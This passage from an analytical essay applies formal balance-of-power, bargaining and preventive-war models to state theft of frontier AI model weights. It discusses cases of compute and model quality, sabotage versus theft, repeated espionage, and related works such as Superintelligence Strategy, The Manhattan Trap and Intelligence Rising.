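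The bystander still faces a state that could destroy it, but a different one. The victim's position worsens much more. Before the theft it could defeat all the other states combined, and now it is inessential, even though it still has all its chips and files.

In general, let A be the quality of the stolen model. The thief becomes predominant if its power exceeds everyone else's combined. Dividing through by A turns this into a condition on compute:

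k_thief > k_victim + Σ (aⱼ / A) × kⱼ

The sum runs over the bystanders, and aⱼ and kⱼ are the model quality and compute of bystander j. A bystander's chips count for less if its models are worse. In case (c), the right-hand side is 30 plus a third of 20, or about 36.7, which is less than the thief's 50.

A thief with no more compute than its victim can never meet this condition. A thief with more than half of all compute always meets it, provided that no bystander has a better model than the stolen one. For thieves between these two cases, the outcome depends on how much compute the bystanders have and how good their models are. If the thief and the bystander in case (c) had 35 units of compute each, the theft would leave the victim with a power of 90, the thief with 105 and the bystander with 35. The thief would have less than half of the total, which is 115, so all three states would be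 essential. The theft would restore blocking as in case (a), even though the thief would overtake the victim.

Case (d) is the opposite of case (c). The victim has 70 units of compute, the thief 20 and the bystander 10, with the same model qualities as before. The theft triples the thief's power from 20 to 60, but the victim's 210 is still far above 140, which is half of the new total. If the bystander also stole the model, the powers would be 210, 60 and 30, and the victim would still be predominant.

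A state with more than half of all compute and a model at least as good as any other stays predominant no matter how many other states copy its model. In case (d), the thief and the bystander would need models about 2.3 times as good as the victim's to reach half of the total, and they can't get such models by stealing from the victim.

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has well over half of the world's AI compute, so a Chinese theft would be much closer to case (d) than to case (c). The United States would be the country best placed to overtake by theft if a developer somewhere with few chips found a much better way to build models. If the actors are single projects instead of countries, the leading American project in AI Futures Project's scenario doesn't have the majority of compute that protects the victim in case (d). China's project has less compute than the American one, though,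 so it still couldn't overtake it by copying its weights.

Case (d) also leaves out power that doesn't come from AI. Suppose each of its three states has another 150 units of that kind. Before the theft they have 360, 170 and 160 units, and the victim is predominant because it has more than half the total, which is 345. The thief gains the same 40 units as before, so the states then have 360, 210 and 160. Half the total is now 365, and the victim is no longer predominant. If all three states have equal amounts of other power, the theft has this effect when each has at least 140 but fewer than 180 units of it. With fewer than 140, the victim stays predominant after the theft, and with 180 or more, it wasn't predominant before.

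This makes case (d) a weak guide to today's world, where several states have nuclear weapons and AI contributes only part of national strength. A theft that looks too small to matter when AI is the only source of strength could still let other states block the leader.

### Would anyone defend the smaller bystander?

Case (b) depends on the claims that all four states were safe before the theft and that the smaller bystander was not safe after it. Other work on the balance of power gives reasons to doubt both.

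The second claim conflicts with one of the two results of Shale Horowitz (not Michael Horowitz, who wrote about military innovation). Under the stronger of Shale Horowitz's two assumptions, the smaller bystander is exposed, as in Niou and Ordeshook's theory, because it no longer belongs to any minimal winning coalition. Under the weaker one, which requires only that some coalition be available to deter an attack, it keeps all 17 of its units. For example, the victim and the larger bystander together have 61 units, so they could stop the thief from seizing the smaller bystander's units. Under this assumption, the smaller bystander loses its bargaining power because of the theft but isn't endangered.

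No state can become predominant by absorbing 17 units, so the usual fear of predominance gives the victim and the larger bystander little reason to act. They would need to expect things to go badly for them later if the thief had 57 units, and they might well expect this. The theft leaves the smaller bystander dependent on this guarantee but may also make the guarantee less reliable, since copying shifts margins as economic growth does, and Horowitz thinks growth can break the mechanism.

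Collective security could also protect the smaller bystander. Under it, states resist any aggressor, whether or not they need the state under attack, so the bystander could survive with no bargaining power. But this would work only if each of the other states trusted the rest to join in. Niou and Ordeshook's *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* considers collective security alongside the balance of power as a possible way to preserve every state's sovereignty without an outside enforcer.

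Looking further ahead does not always favour the weak. The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model a society in which a group with more "guns" can eliminate a group with fewer, and the winners can then turn on one another. The winners share a fixed prize but do not gain the losers' guns. A coalition lasts if no part of it could both defeat the rest and hold together afterwards. In a world of three states with different strengths, where any two together are stronger than the third, two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to join, so all three survive.

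The exception to this argument is a thief that copies enough to match its victim exactly, because it then has nothing to fear from the victim. If the victim and the thief each have 60 units and the bystander has 15, the two could eliminate the bystander and then coexist, since neither could defeat the other. If the thief had only 59 units, it would expect the victim to attack it once the bystander was gone, so it would want the bystander to survive. The theft in case (a) therefore protects the bystander better if it leaves the thief slightly weaker than the victim.

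In case (b), if the victim and the thief have exactly 40 units each, both bystanders are eliminated, because the two strong states can win together and trust each other afterwards. If the thief stops at 39, the two strong states need a third member to keep the peace between them. If the winners share the prize in proportion to their military strength, they would choose the smaller bystander, because a partner with 17 units claims less than one with 21. The larger bystander is then eliminated, whereas before the theft the other three states would have eliminated the victim. The smallest state is therefore not necessarily the one at risk. This conclusion depends partly on the assumption that conquerors absorb what they conquer, which fits territory and factories better than it fits a country's engineers.

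The first claim, that all four states were safe before the theft, assumes that states will combine against a threat whenever they can. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made this a general law in 1979, arguing that balances tend to form whether or not any state aims for one. Powell, in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), argues that many common claims about how threatened states behave do not hold up in formal models. Özgüler (2013), in *Conflictual Peacetime International Politics*, reports that Powell found no general tendency to balance when he analyzed how three states align. States can also bandwagon, which means joining the stronger side, or pass the buck by leaving others to resist.

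Powell's finding applies most directly to case (a), which has three states. The theft there makes it possible for the thief and the bystander to resist the victim, but the bystander may not take the risk. It could wait, or side with whichever of the other two looks more likely to win. In case (b), the finding suggests that the theft changed less than it first appears. The smaller bystander was never as safe as the first theorem implies, so it had less safety to lose. It still lost some, because before the theft a partner that chose to defend it would have formed a winning coalition with it.

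The historical record fits Powell better than Waltz. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined international systems from over two thousand years and found no general tendency towards balance. Throughout history, many states have failed to save others that they had good reason to save.

Özgüler's own model describes peacetime, when a state has to divide its forces among all its potential rivals instead of concentrating them on one. The model settles when the two states in each pair direct equal force at each other, a condition Özgüler calls bilateral equilibrium. Özgüler finds this outcome likely when no state dominates and the strong ones actively pursue their own security, but also precarious, since all states are then equally insecure.

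Such a division exists after the theft in case (b). The victim and the thief each direct 21 units at each other, 10.5 at the larger bystander and 8.5 at the smaller one, and both bystanders direct the same amounts back. The smaller bystander's 17 units equal the 17 directed at it, so in this model the theft does not make it uniquely vulnerable. The two models agree about the other cases. In case (a), such a division exists only after the theft. In cases (c) and (d), none exists before or after it, because one state always has more units than the rest can match. Case (b) is therefore the only one of the four in which the danger depends on states joining forces. A country in the smaller bystander's position might notice no change in ordinary times and discover its weakness only when two others agreed to attack it together.

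Apart from the historical studies, all of this is theory. A more direct test is to have people play these states and see who survives. In *Balance of Power and System Stability*, the political scientist Douglas Van Belle did this with a seven-player simulation of international politics. Running it online produced far more games than a classroom could, enough for statistical analysis. Van Belle compared the distribution of power and the number of players with how many were left at the end, and used five hypotheses to test whether propositions from game theory held for people in a messier setting than the models allow.

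Van Belle found some clear results when testing the factors separately. Testing them together produced what Van Belle calls a "modest surprise", which led to suggestions for revising the theory and for further tests. The division of power may therefore matter for survival, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other conditions. This is a reason not to put much weight on the two-unit shortfall in case (b). Seven human players have to estimate one another's strength and intentions, and they can keep an ally they no longer need or abandon one they still need.

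A companion study, *Regime change and system stability* (Van Belle, 2000), used a seven-player simulation to examine one of those other conditions, changes of domestic political regime. These changes increased the threats to players' survival and made the system significantly less likely to remain stable, even though Van Belle had designed the simulation to emphasise the international system over domestic politics. A change of government in the victim or the larger bystander could therefore endanger the smaller bystander without any theft, or could bring to power someone willing to defend it after one. Neither simulation was about copying, so repeating the game with a rule that let players copy one another's strength would show whether people really abandon the smaller bystander when the arithmetic allows it.

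## What rivals can do before, during and after a theft

The four cases compare the division of power before and after a theft, as if nobody could act in between. In practice, a government's options depend on whether it sees the theft coming, catches it under way or learns of it months later.

### A transfer too fast to answer

Victims survive in Wagner's model partly because conquest is slow. When two states attack a third, the victim can oppose only one of them, and what it keeps depends on whether the attacker it opposes changes sides before the other attacker has absorbed too much. Wagner calls the exact form of this result somewhat artificial, but thinks the general point holds without it.

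Suppose three states have 100 units each, so an attacker can gain 50 before it reaches half the total. If the attacker absorbs 10 units a month and the other two states need two months to redirect their forces, they have three months to decide. If it absorbs 30 units a month, it will have 160 by the time the redirected forces arrive, even if they set out on the first day.

Copying a model's weights takes hours to weeks, depending on how well the developer restricts its connections. The copying may be finished before anyone notices and can interrupt it. An army can drive a conqueror out of a half-absorbed province and return it to its owner, but nobody can return stolen weights in that sense, because the developer never lost them.

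The thief still needs time to put the model to use, so other states can respond before the thief's power has grown. But they have to target something other than the transfer, such as the thief's supply of chips.

Copying also weakens the rivalry between attackers that protects the victim in Wagner's model. Only one attacker can absorb a given province, but two thieves can each copy the whole model. They still have some reason to oppose each other, because each copy lowers the other thief's share. If one of the three states copies 20 units from another, it has 120 of 320, or 37.5%, and if the third then copies the same model, the first thief's share falls to about 35%. But neither thief is close to half the total, so neither has the reason Wagner gives for rescuing the victim.

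A weak state that expects a theft can't always protect itself in advance. In case (b), the smaller bystander could have ceded 10 of its 17 units to the strongest state, bringing that state to exactly half the total. If the theft still went ahead as before, the division would be 50, 40, 21 and 7, and half the total would be 59. No group of partners would need the bystander's remaining 7 units to win, so ceding the 10 units would have protected it only until the theft.

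### Thefts that nobody knows about

All of this assumes that states know who holds what. If a thief hides its success, everyone else will be wrong about how power is divided.

In case (a), the theft raises the thief from 25 units to 60, so the thief and the bystander together can block the victim. But the theft doesn't deter a victim that hasn't noticed it. The victim still thinks it has 60 units against 40, so it may attack and find itself fighting 75 units. The bystander may also give in to the victim's demands because it doesn't know that the thief is now a partner worth joining.

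Case (b) is worse because the victim and the smaller bystander wrongly believe they still have a majority. Their 57 units would be a majority of 100, but the real total is 118, and the other two states have 61. The pair might reject a compromise or start a war because of this mistake. Secrecy therefore removes most of the bystander's benefit from the theft in case (a) and adds the risk of miscalculation to the existing danger in case (b).

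A thief that wants to deter others with a stolen model has to show them what the model can do. Doing so might expose its spies and provoke retaliation, but the thief could claim to have built the model itself. If its laboratories were only a few months behind, outsiders would find that claim hard to disprove.

A leading state can also make the opposite mistake and suspect a theft that hasn't happened. It may then offer unnecessary concessions or attack a rival that has gained nothing. No government has publicly confirmed a state theft of frontier weights, so anyone estimating China's AI power has to guess whether one has happened, and could be wrong in either direction.

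### Power moves and benefits stay where they were

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars come from disagreement about relative strength. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, accepts that such disagreement may be an important cause but shows that war can start even when both sides agree about the odds.

In Powell's model, two states bargain over territory. They take turns to propose a division, and a state that receives an offer can accept it, reject it and make its own, or attack. War ends with one side holding everything. For either state, let q be its present share of the benefits, p its chance of winning a war, and c the cost of fighting as a fraction of everything at stake. If states don't mind risk, a state prefers war to the status quo when

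p − c > q

Powell calls such a state dissatisfied. Because fighting is costly, at most one of the two can be dissatisfied at a time.

Suppose a leader has 70 units of power and its rival has 30, and they divide territory, markets and influence in the same proportion. The rival then copies a model and rises to 70. If each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of power, which is an assumption and not part of Powell's results, the rival's chance rises from 30% to 50%, while its share of the benefits is still 30%. The rival now expects to gain from war if its losses from fighting would be less than 20% of the value of what is at stake.

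Copying a model opens a wider gap between a thief's power and its benefits than conquest does. A state that seizes a province gets the province's benefits along with its power, whereas a thief that copies a model gains power without the benefits that usually come with it and has to extract them from others.

The thief need not fight to gain from the stolen weights. In Powell's model, there is no war if each side knows the other's costs, however power is divided. The satisfied state, here the leader, offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting and fighting. If the theft gave the thief an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 5% of what is at stake, the leader would raise the thief's share from 30% to 45%.

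The danger comes from not knowing those costs. In Powell's worked case, each side believes the other's cost is equally likely to be anything from nothing to the full value of everything at stake. The probability of war is then

|p − q| − |p − q|²

until the gap reaches one half, after which it stays at a quarter. For the thief the gap is 0.2, so the probability is 0.2 − 0.04, or 16%. It was zero before the theft. A leader whose own cost of war is below 60% of the stakes offers no concession at all and accepts a one-in-five chance of attack. A leader with higher costs offers something, and the risk falls as its offer rises.

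These figures depend heavily on the assumed range of costs, and 16% isn't a forecast for any real pair of countries. But Powell finds that, whatever states believe about costs, war is least likely when the division of benefits mirrors the division of power, whether or not either division is equal, so long as neither state likes risk for its own sake. A theft that makes two states equally powerful can therefore make war more likely than it was when they were unequal.

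### What a war could still destroy

A victim can't get stolen weights back by going to war. It could try to destroy every copy, but a copy of about a terabyte fits on an ordinary disk, and the thief can hide as many disks as it likes.

Chips are a better target because, under the product formula, a thief that loses half its compute loses half its AI power. To push the thief in the last example from 70 units back to 30, the leader would have to destroy about 57% of the thief's chips, assuming that all the thief's power comes from AI. Destroying the same share before the theft would also limit the thief to 30 units afterward, and the leader would be fighting a weaker opponent.

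The thief can also attack the leader's chips. A leader that relies on a few enormous data centres would therefore take a considerable risk by attacking the thief's chips first, even if it has many more of its own.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

The last comparison is the basic argument for preventive war, which is that a state that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight now. But war destroys things that both sides want, so the rising state should be willing to make concessions to its rival to avoid an attack. Powell (2006) treats war as a commitment problem and explains why the rising state sometimes can't prevent an attack this way.

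The rising state can promise to be generous later, but once it is strong, nobody can make it keep the promise. It can credibly offer at most everything available now, plus whatever would be left later after it took what its new strength could win. If that is less than the declining state could secure by fighting at once, the bargain fails, even though each side knows everything about the other.

Let M₁(t) be what the rising state can guarantee itself by fighting at time t, and M₂(t) the same for the declining state. B is the total value of everything they have to divide, now and in future, and δ is the weight that states put on the next period relative to this one. Bargaining breaks down when

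δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much the rising state's position improves in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states save by not fighting. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because a slow shift gives the states many periods to adjust their bargain.

For a single shift in power between states that care a great deal about the future, Powell reduces the condition for war to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. If a theft changes the two sides' resources from 70 and 30 to 70 and 70, Δ is 0.2. A leading state that was certain of the theft would then prefer to attack first if war would destroy less than a sixth of the stakes. If it thought the chance of theft was one in four, the expected shift would be 5 percentage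 points, and war would have to destroy less than about 5% of the stakes.

Δ can't exceed 1, so no shift is large enough to satisfy the condition if war would destroy half or more of the stakes. A full nuclear war would surely do that. In the model, nuclear powers therefore have little reason to start an all-out war over an expected theft, but the result is less reassuring about limited attacks that each side hopes to contain.

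After the theft, the thief may lose power relative to the victim, because the stolen model becomes outdated as the victim improves its own. If the victim in the example doubles the quality of its model and the thief doesn't improve its copy, the thief's share of power falls from a half to a third. A thief that expects this has a reason to press its demands early, and a victim that has just discovered a theft has a reason to drag out negotiations.

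Niou and Ordeshook wrote about preventive war in 1987, after their original theory of coalitions. When there are more than two states, a declining state may need partners to fight such a war, and case (b) shows how an expected theft changes a potential partner's calculations. Before the theft, the victim and the smaller bystander have 57 of 100 units and could defeat the thief together. They could then divide its 22 units so that the victim had 50 and the bystander 29. Normally the thief could hope to dissuade the bystander by offering it a better deal, but a bystander that knows the theft will leave it useless as a partner has little reason to trust the offer. The bystander is in the most danger from the theft, so it may be keener on preventive war than the victim.

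A victim that fears being overtaken has a stronger motive. In case (c), the victim has 30 units of compute and the thief has 50, and the theft makes the thief predominant. Destroying 14 units of the thief's compute before the theft would prevent this without conquest, and at that point the victim is still stronger than the other two states combined.

### Small slices and sudden jumps

States usually try to shift the balance of power themselves, by bargaining over things, such as territory, that make the winner stronger in the next round. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) asks whether this leads to war. War might seem likely, since any concession strengthens the opponent for later disputes.

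In Fearon's game, one state changes the division of territory before the other can respond. The other can then accept the change or fight. If it fights at once, its chances of winning still depend on the old division, because its opponent hasn't had time to exploit the gain. If it waits, it faces a stronger opponent.

A theft of weights has the same timing. A victim that finds out before the thief has the model running can respond at the old odds, 70 to 30 in the example, but one that finds out a year later may have to respond at 50 to 50. Detection within days therefore helps the victim a good deal, even though it can't undo the theft.

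Fearon finds that war doesn't usually follow when concessions strengthen the side that receives them. The stronger bargainer takes a series of slices of territory, each too small to be worth a war. For example, each slice is 1% of the territory if a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, war would do the conceding state damage equal to the value of one year's use of all the territory, and each year counts for 90% as much as the year before. If territory had no effect on power, the state would concede 10% at once. It therefore resists harder when concessions strengthen its opponent, but it still concedes.

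Distillation looks a lot like this. American developers have lost capability to Chinese companies through millions of exchanges, none of which alone would justify more than closing an account. Washington has answered with accusations and threats of sanctions. Fearon's model suggests this could go on for a long time, though uncertainty over how much the Chinese companies gained could also explain the mild response.

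How much one state can take from another in small steps depends on how sharply small gains change the odds of victory. If they change the odds only slightly when the two states are about equal, the states settle near an even division, but if they change the odds a lot, the weaker state gradually disappears, or nearly does. An AI advantage that decided wars would put states in the second situation.

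War becomes possible in Fearon's model if leaders enjoy risk, if the prize comes in indivisible pieces, or if a small gain sharply raises a state's odds of winning. Fearon's example of such a gain is strategic ground like the Golan Heights. The state that wants the heights can't credibly promise not to exploit them, so its rival may fight instead of giving them up.

Model weights are more like the heights than a slice of territory, because a thief with the complete file can use the whole model at once. Fearon finds that when pieces are indivisible and states are patient, rough equality and extreme inequality are both peaceful, while moderate inequality leads to war. A theft that made a very weak state only moderately weak could therefore move two states from a safe range into a dangerous one.

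Powell argues that two states fighting over an indivisible prize could always draw lots instead, with the same chances they would have in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. They don't because the loser may not honour the result. A promise to share AI has the same problem. A leader could offer its rival access to its best model through a paid service, but it could switch the service off at any time. A rival that has stolen the weights doesn't have to rely on the leader's promise, at least until the copy is out of date.

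### Stealing a model or sabotaging it

A state that is falling behind can also try to stop the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this if a rival seems close to dominating everyone else with AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The threat can work without being carried out, because a state that expects others to disable its project has less reason to begin it.

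"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of escalation that starts with spying on developers' communications and staff, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. The paper describes the lower rungs as fairly easy to reach. An undiscovered flaw in iPhones or the office messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most companies, and training runs fail unpredictably even without interference, which would help hide sabotage. Burying data centres out of reach of missiles would make construction take three to five times as long.

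Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of weights on the same rung as covert sabotage. This makes sense from the victim's side, because an intruder who can copy weights may also be able to tamper with them. But the two acts affect power very differently. Take Epoch AI's compute shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China, and treat the remaining 18% as one bystander. Suppose everyone starts with equally good models and the United States then develops one that is three times as good.

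| China's response | United States | China | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 216 units (89%) | 10 units (4%) | 18 units (7%) |
| Steals the new model | 216 units (82%) | 30 units (11%) | 18 units (7%) |
| Sabotages the new model | 72 units (72%) | 10 units (10%) | 18 units (18%) |

Under the product formula, China does slightly better by stealing the model than by sabotaging it, and the United States would much prefer the theft. The bystander loses most of its relative power unless the sabotage succeeds. The two rivals therefore share an interest, at least in relative power, in a theft that leaves everybody else further behind.

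The table covers only power. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that the leader will lose control of its own AI and endanger every country. China can't remove that danger by stealing the model, and it would be running a second copy, perhaps with less understanding of how the developer kept the first one under control. Theft may be enough for a government that worries mainly about domination, but one that worries mainly about loss of control has to sabotage the project or negotiate.

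A theft also makes later sabotage harder. Before the theft, a saboteur can ruin the only training run. Afterwards, two states have the finished model, so a saboteur has to disable the chips of both to stop its use.

Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to secure weights, chiefly against terrorists and small pariah states, but they also want rival powers to see enough of one another's projects to know when to make a threat. A developer could in principle secure its weights while letting inspectors examine what it is training, and the proposal includes AI inspectors that would report on compliance without revealing code. Nobody has yet built such a system for rival governments to rely on. Until someone does, better security against thieves will probably also make a project harder for rivals to watch.

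In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticised the proposal. They doubted that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough to agree on when it had gone too far, or be confident that sabotage would set the rival back for long. A slightly better training run is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. Theft strengthens the objection about visibility, because a state that has secretly copied its rival's best model may look harmless to observers who watch only its training runs.

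### Spied on or attacked

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman find the same threats much less stabilising. They assume that artificial superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and consider an American project to build it. China may keep pace if it can spy on the project. If it can't, it may attack before the project succeeds, since it would otherwise lose its nuclear deterrent and perhaps its independence.

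They think an attacker might try to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and they don't rule out tactical nuclear ones. Tight security makes a limited attack easier in one respect, because a project that moves everything into a few isolated sites to keep spies out leaves an enemy with fewer targets to hit.

*The Manhattan Trap* considers three ways the trap might be avoided. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would reveal a project that size. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

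The argument is strong if its assumptions hold, and it is explicitly aimed at people who accept them. It is weaker if AI progress brings a large but not decisive advantage, because China would then have less to fear from falling behind and the United States would have less to gain from a perfect secret. Powell's condition also limits how much a laggard would risk. A state with a 30% chance of winning a war today can lose at most 30 percentage points, so it wouldn't attack if war would destroy more than about 23% of the stakes. A cyberattack that stayed limited would meet that condition much more easily than an invasion, although it would probably gain only a delay.

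The dilemma also suggests that a leak could prevent a war. Suppose two states have equally good models, but the leader has 70% of the chips and the laggard has 30%. If the leader triples the quality of its model, the laggard's share of power falls from 30% to 12.5%. By Powell's condition, a laggard that foresaw this would be tempted to attack if war would destroy less than about 15% of the stakes. If it expected to steal the new model and regain its 30% share, the temptation would disappear. The leader would still have 70% of the power, as it did at the start.

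In the earlier example, by contrast, theft cut the leader's share from 70% to 50% because the two states had equal compute and the leader's whole advantage was its model. A leader that is ahead in chips can tolerate a lot of theft, because copying its model only brings rivals back to their share of the chips, whereas a leader that is ahead only in models has much more to lose and therefore more reason to strike first. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so it is closer to the safer position.

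The calming effect may be too fragile to base a policy on, because it depends on the laggard's confidence that its spies will succeed. If the leader suddenly improved its security, that confidence could vanish just as the leader's model was pulling ahead. The leader may also want a larger share than it had before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the likelihood of theft is a reason not to race at all. Their argument is compatible with the calming effect, because the same prospect of theft that reassures the laggard makes the race less worthwhile for the leader.

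### What happens when people play it out

Nobody has observed a race to superintelligence, but people have simulated one in a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players act as governments, usually the United States and China, and as companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would transform the world. An independent interviewer asked the three lead facilitators, who had overseen almost 200 hours of play, what they remembered.

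The facilitators recall theft of weights or algorithmic secrets as one of the most common events in the games, though they don't give a count in their summary. Players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military action to stop the other from deploying its AI. Yet the teams often reached comparable AI capabilities at about the same time. Theft may have helped the laggards catch up, but the facilitators don't report whether it did.

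If expected theft reliably calmed the losing side, we would expect fewer attacks in games where theft was so common. The attacks are therefore weak evidence against the calming effect. A proper test would compare games with and without successful thefts. The players may also have been bolder with their armies because they knew they were in a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed the exercise partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it wasn't a neutral experiment.

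Agreements between the blocs were hard to reach, and players often deceived one another even after signing them. The facilitators came to think that a promise to respect each state's autonomy was often necessary for a good outcome, and they grew more accepting of a Chinese victory if there was such a promise. This fits Powell's account of why bargains fail. The losing side fears what the winner will do with its new strength, and a promise helps only if the loser can believe it. Katzke and Futerman cite the same games to support their claim that runners-up may attack, so the two works don't provide independent evidence for it.

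*AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a single theft in more detail. China steals the weights of the leading American company's model early in 2027. The American president authorises cyberattacks on the main Chinese developer in response, but they do little damage because China has already isolated much of its compute from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan. These events are fictional, so they aren't evidence of how likely any of them is. Their order is plausible, though, because the United States can't recover the weights and so attacks the project running them, which China has reason to protect in advance.

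## Security, sharing and repeated theft over the long run

"AI 2027" describes a single theft, but a state with a spy inside a developer may be able to steal one model after another. Over several years, the balance of power then depends on how often the state succeeds.

### Stealing once a year

Suppose a rival copies the leader's best model every 12 months and does no research of its own. Each theft brings it level with the leader. Its lag then grows by a month every month until the next theft, so it averages six months and never exceeds 12. Without theft, the lag would keep growing.

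| Months between thefts | Average lag | Thief's model relative to the frontier, on average | Improvement on the day of a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 months | 59% | about 3-fold |
| 12 | 6 months | 39% | about 10-fold |
| 24 | 12 months | 21% | about 100-fold |

The last two columns use METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months and treat the time horizon as a measure of quality, so they are much rougher than the lags.

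Real thieves succeed at irregular intervals. If a thief succeeds once a year on average but at random times, its average lag is 12 months, compared with six if the thefts were evenly spaced, because the long gaps between thefts take up most of the time.

Better security lengthens the lag by making more attempts fail. If the thief tries once a year and each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the average lag rises from six months to 18 months. Successes are two years apart on average, and sometimes several attempts fail in a row.

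The effect is much smaller against a thief with good laboratories. Suppose the thief's own models are always eight months behind the leader's, which is within Dan Wang's range for China. It uses a stolen model until its own models catch up with it, so its lag never exceeds eight months. Yearly thefts reduce its average lag to 5.3 months, and security that stops half of them raises the average only to 6.7 months. A thief without laboratories can often download an open-weight model, which limits its lag in the same way.

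With repeated theft, a state may also be able to block an attack at some times of the year but not at others. Case (a) ended with 60 units each for the victim and the thief and 15 for the bystander. Suppose all their power comes from AI and only the victim improves its model. The other two can block the victim until it has more than 75 units and is predominant again, which takes about five weeks at METR's rate. A year after the first theft, the victim has about 600 units. A second theft brings the thief level with it, but the bystander still has only 15, so the victim is predominant again after about four days. If each state also had 100 units of power from other sources, the other two could block the victim for about five and a half months after the first theft and about four weeks after the second.

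### Building a lead or guarding it

A leader that expects theft has less reason to build a lead and more reason to protect the one it has. Suppose each advance puts it eight months ahead, and each month is worth $100 million. Without theft, the advance is worth $800 million. If thefts happen at random, once a year on average, the expected lead falls to about 5.8 months and the advance is worth about $580 million. Security that halves the rate of theft raises this to about $680 million, so the leader should be willing to pay nearly $100 million per advance for it.

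AI advances make security more valuable because there is more to steal, and better security makes those advances more valuable. A leader that expects theft could therefore slow down, or spend more on security and keep advancing at the same pace. It is more likely to slow down if good security is expensive or takes years to build.

*Against racing to AGI* gives a reason to expect a large loss. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that no single step in AI capability may be enough to dominate other states, and that a leader might have to be many steps ahead. It is hard to get that far ahead of a rival that can steal the latest model and has the skill to use and improve it.

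Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma. Two states get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. They don't calculate how theft would change these payoffs, but it would probably reduce the 4 and raise the 0. If the lone racer's payoff fell below 3, neither state would want to race against a state that held back. The game would then be what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*, in which each state races only if it expects the other to. If the payoff for holding back against a racing rival also rose above 2, a state would do better to let its rival pay for the research and then steal the result.

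These payoffs represent racing as a single choice. Three formal models describe the race in more detail, but none includes stolen weights, so conclusions about theft are inferences from their results.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) models two states, a leader and a laggard. In each period, both decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both states. At some unknown level of knowledge, a state reaches transformative AI, which benefits it and harms its rival in every later period. The leader can also share some of its knowledge with the laggard.

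Stafford and Trager look for a pact in which the laggard stops its research and, each time the leader discovers something, the leader shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both stop cooperating permanently. Under the pact, the leader gains a safe path to transformative AI, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents.

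When ordinary AI advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up the race. When they are worth more and the stakes of transformative AI are high, the pact may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one worked case, it works only when the gap is two discoveries. If the gap is one, the laggard prefers to race because it might win. If the gap is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries. The pact becomes impossible in this case if losing the race is less harmful, because the leader then has too little to fear.

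Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge would work. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to restart the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal.

Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Some historians doubt that the United States intended this trade, and there is evidence that states receiving civilian help are more likely to seek weapons. Stafford and Trager answer that the promise of help was essential to getting other countries to accept the treaty.

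By inference, theft could help or destroy such a pact, depending on how much of the gap it closes. In the worked case, a pact would become possible if theft cut the gap from three discoveries to two, but would end if theft cut it from two to one. Stolen weights could close the whole gap at once. Distillation closes only part of it, so it seems more likely to leave a gap at which a pact is possible. If theft happened every year, the gap would keep growing and closing, so any period in which a pact was possible would be short.

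Theft also weakens the leader's bargaining position. The leader can withhold discoveries to punish a laggard that breaks the pact, but this has little effect if the laggard can steal them. Cheating would also be harder to detect. In one extension of the model, secret research may cause an accident that exposes the laggard, a risk it would avoid by stealing discoveries the leader has already tested.

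### When catching up makes a laggard more careful

A theft that rules out a pact might still make the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, models two states competing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which rises randomly over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version up to its level. A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but a state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge is more likely to cause a disaster for both. At level 3 the technology is safe.

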